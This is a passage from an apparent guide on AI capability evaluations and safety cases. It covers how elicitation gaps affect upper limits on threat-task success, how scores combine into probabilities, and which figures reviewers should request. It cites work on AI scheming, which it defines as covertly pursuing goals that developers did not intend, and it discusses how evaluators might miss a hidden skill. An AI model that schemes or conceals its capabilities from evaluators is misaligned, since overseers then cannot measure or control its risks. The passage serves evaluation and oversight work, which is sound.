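| 100% | 21% | 34% | 61% |
| 80% | 26% | 39% | 63% |
| 50% | 42% | 52% | 71% |

If g is about 21 per cent or less, the score gives no limit. The table also treats g as known, but the evaluator has only an estimate from other tasks. A low estimate is safer than the average, because an average of 80 per cent could mean that elicitation worked fully on four pairs of tasks and failed completely on the fifth, and the real proxy might resemble the fifth.

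It is better to count complete failures separately. If elicitation fails completely on one proxy in ten, a limit that would otherwise be too low in at most 5 per cent of evaluations could be too low in up to 15 per cent.

Even a limit calculated by running R[M] depends on the prompts and tools that R provides. In an earlier example, a debugger tripled M's success rate. If evaluators calculated a limit of 21 per cent without the debugger, an attacker who had one might reach 63 per cent.

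### From success rates to probabilities

A 95 per cent upper limit of 0.21 does not mean that t has a 95 per cent probability of being below 0.21. That probability also depends on how likely the capability was before the test. Safety cases need some way to combine such judgements, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out how capability evaluations do so, usually without making every step explicit:

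1. Draw a graph of the relevant capabilities and how they depend on one another.
2. Choose tasks that measure them.
3. Run each task and turn the result into a probability that the model can do it.
4. Combine these into a probability that the model has the capability of concern.

A reduction helps with the third and fourth steps because it gives evaluators a formula relating proxy performance to threat performance, so they don't have to judge the relationship themselves. It does not help them decide whether the graph is complete. Balesni and colleagues list completeness as a separate assumption, along with the assumptions that the tasks cover the graph and resemble real use.

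They also assume that elicitation brings the model close to its best performance, or that evaluators know how to extrapolate from what they observed. Dividing by g is one simple way to extrapolate. If a model never succeeds at a task, Balesni and colleagues suggest breaking the task into smaller steps to estimate a probability above zero, though they note criticism of one such method. In the password example, recording how often M gets past each program would be much more informative than recording only complete passwords.

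Suppose evaluators give a 20 per cent probability that M can trigger 60 per cent of flaws, and an 80 per cent probability that it can trigger none. If M has the skill, they see a 30 per cent chance that their elicitation will miss it completely and leave M guessing. M then scores 52 out of 100 on the standalone test.

M would have scored around 80 if it had the skill and elicitation had worked fully, so its score practically rules out that case. That leaves the 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent chance that M has the skill but elicitation missed it, and the 80 per cent chance that M never had it. The probability that M has the skill is therefore 6/86, or about 7 per cent. Asking 1,000 questions instead of 100 would not change this, because the remaining doubt is about elicitation rather than luck. If the evaluators had run R[M] with good prompts and tools and seen the same score, the probability would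 have fallen almost to zero.

Using more proxies helps only if their elicitation fails for different reasons. With three proxies and independent failures, the chance that elicitation misses the skill on all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent, and the probability that M has the skill falls to about 0.7 per cent. If one cause, such as a general refusal to write attacks, hides the skill on all three, the probability stays at 7 per cent.

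These figures depend heavily on the initial 20 and 30 per cent, which are guesses. Balesni and colleagues express the risk from scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, as the product of three probabilities: that the system can scheme, that it will if it can, and that this leads to an unacceptable outcome. They say this helps organise an argument, but warn that any numbers from current methods would very likely be miscalibrated. Evaluators can reasonably calculate the result for several starting values and report the range.

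### Figures a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer can repeat these calculations if the evaluators report:

- **The dangerous rate.** Evaluators should state which success rate at the threat task would be unacceptable, and for how many attempts. A model that succeeds only 1 per cent of the time still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success against 100 independent targets.
- **The score and its upper limit.** This includes the number of questions, the number of correct answers, and whether the score comes from R[M] or a standalone test.
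- **The formula from threat rate to proxy score.** It should specify how many calls must succeed, how many retries R allows, how R checks each answer, and what R scores with a useless solver.
- **The match between instances.** Evaluators should give an estimate of p, or M's success rates on harmless samples of both the test instances and ordinary targets.
- **The share brought out by elicitation.** For a standalone test, this means g for every harmless pair of tasks, including the worst one. For R[M], it means how much M's threat performance varied with different prompts and tools.
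- **The limit under less favourable assumptions.** With 52 correct out of 100, for example, the limit on t is 21 per cent if g is 100 per cent and p is 1, but 71 per cent if g is 50 per cent and p is 2.
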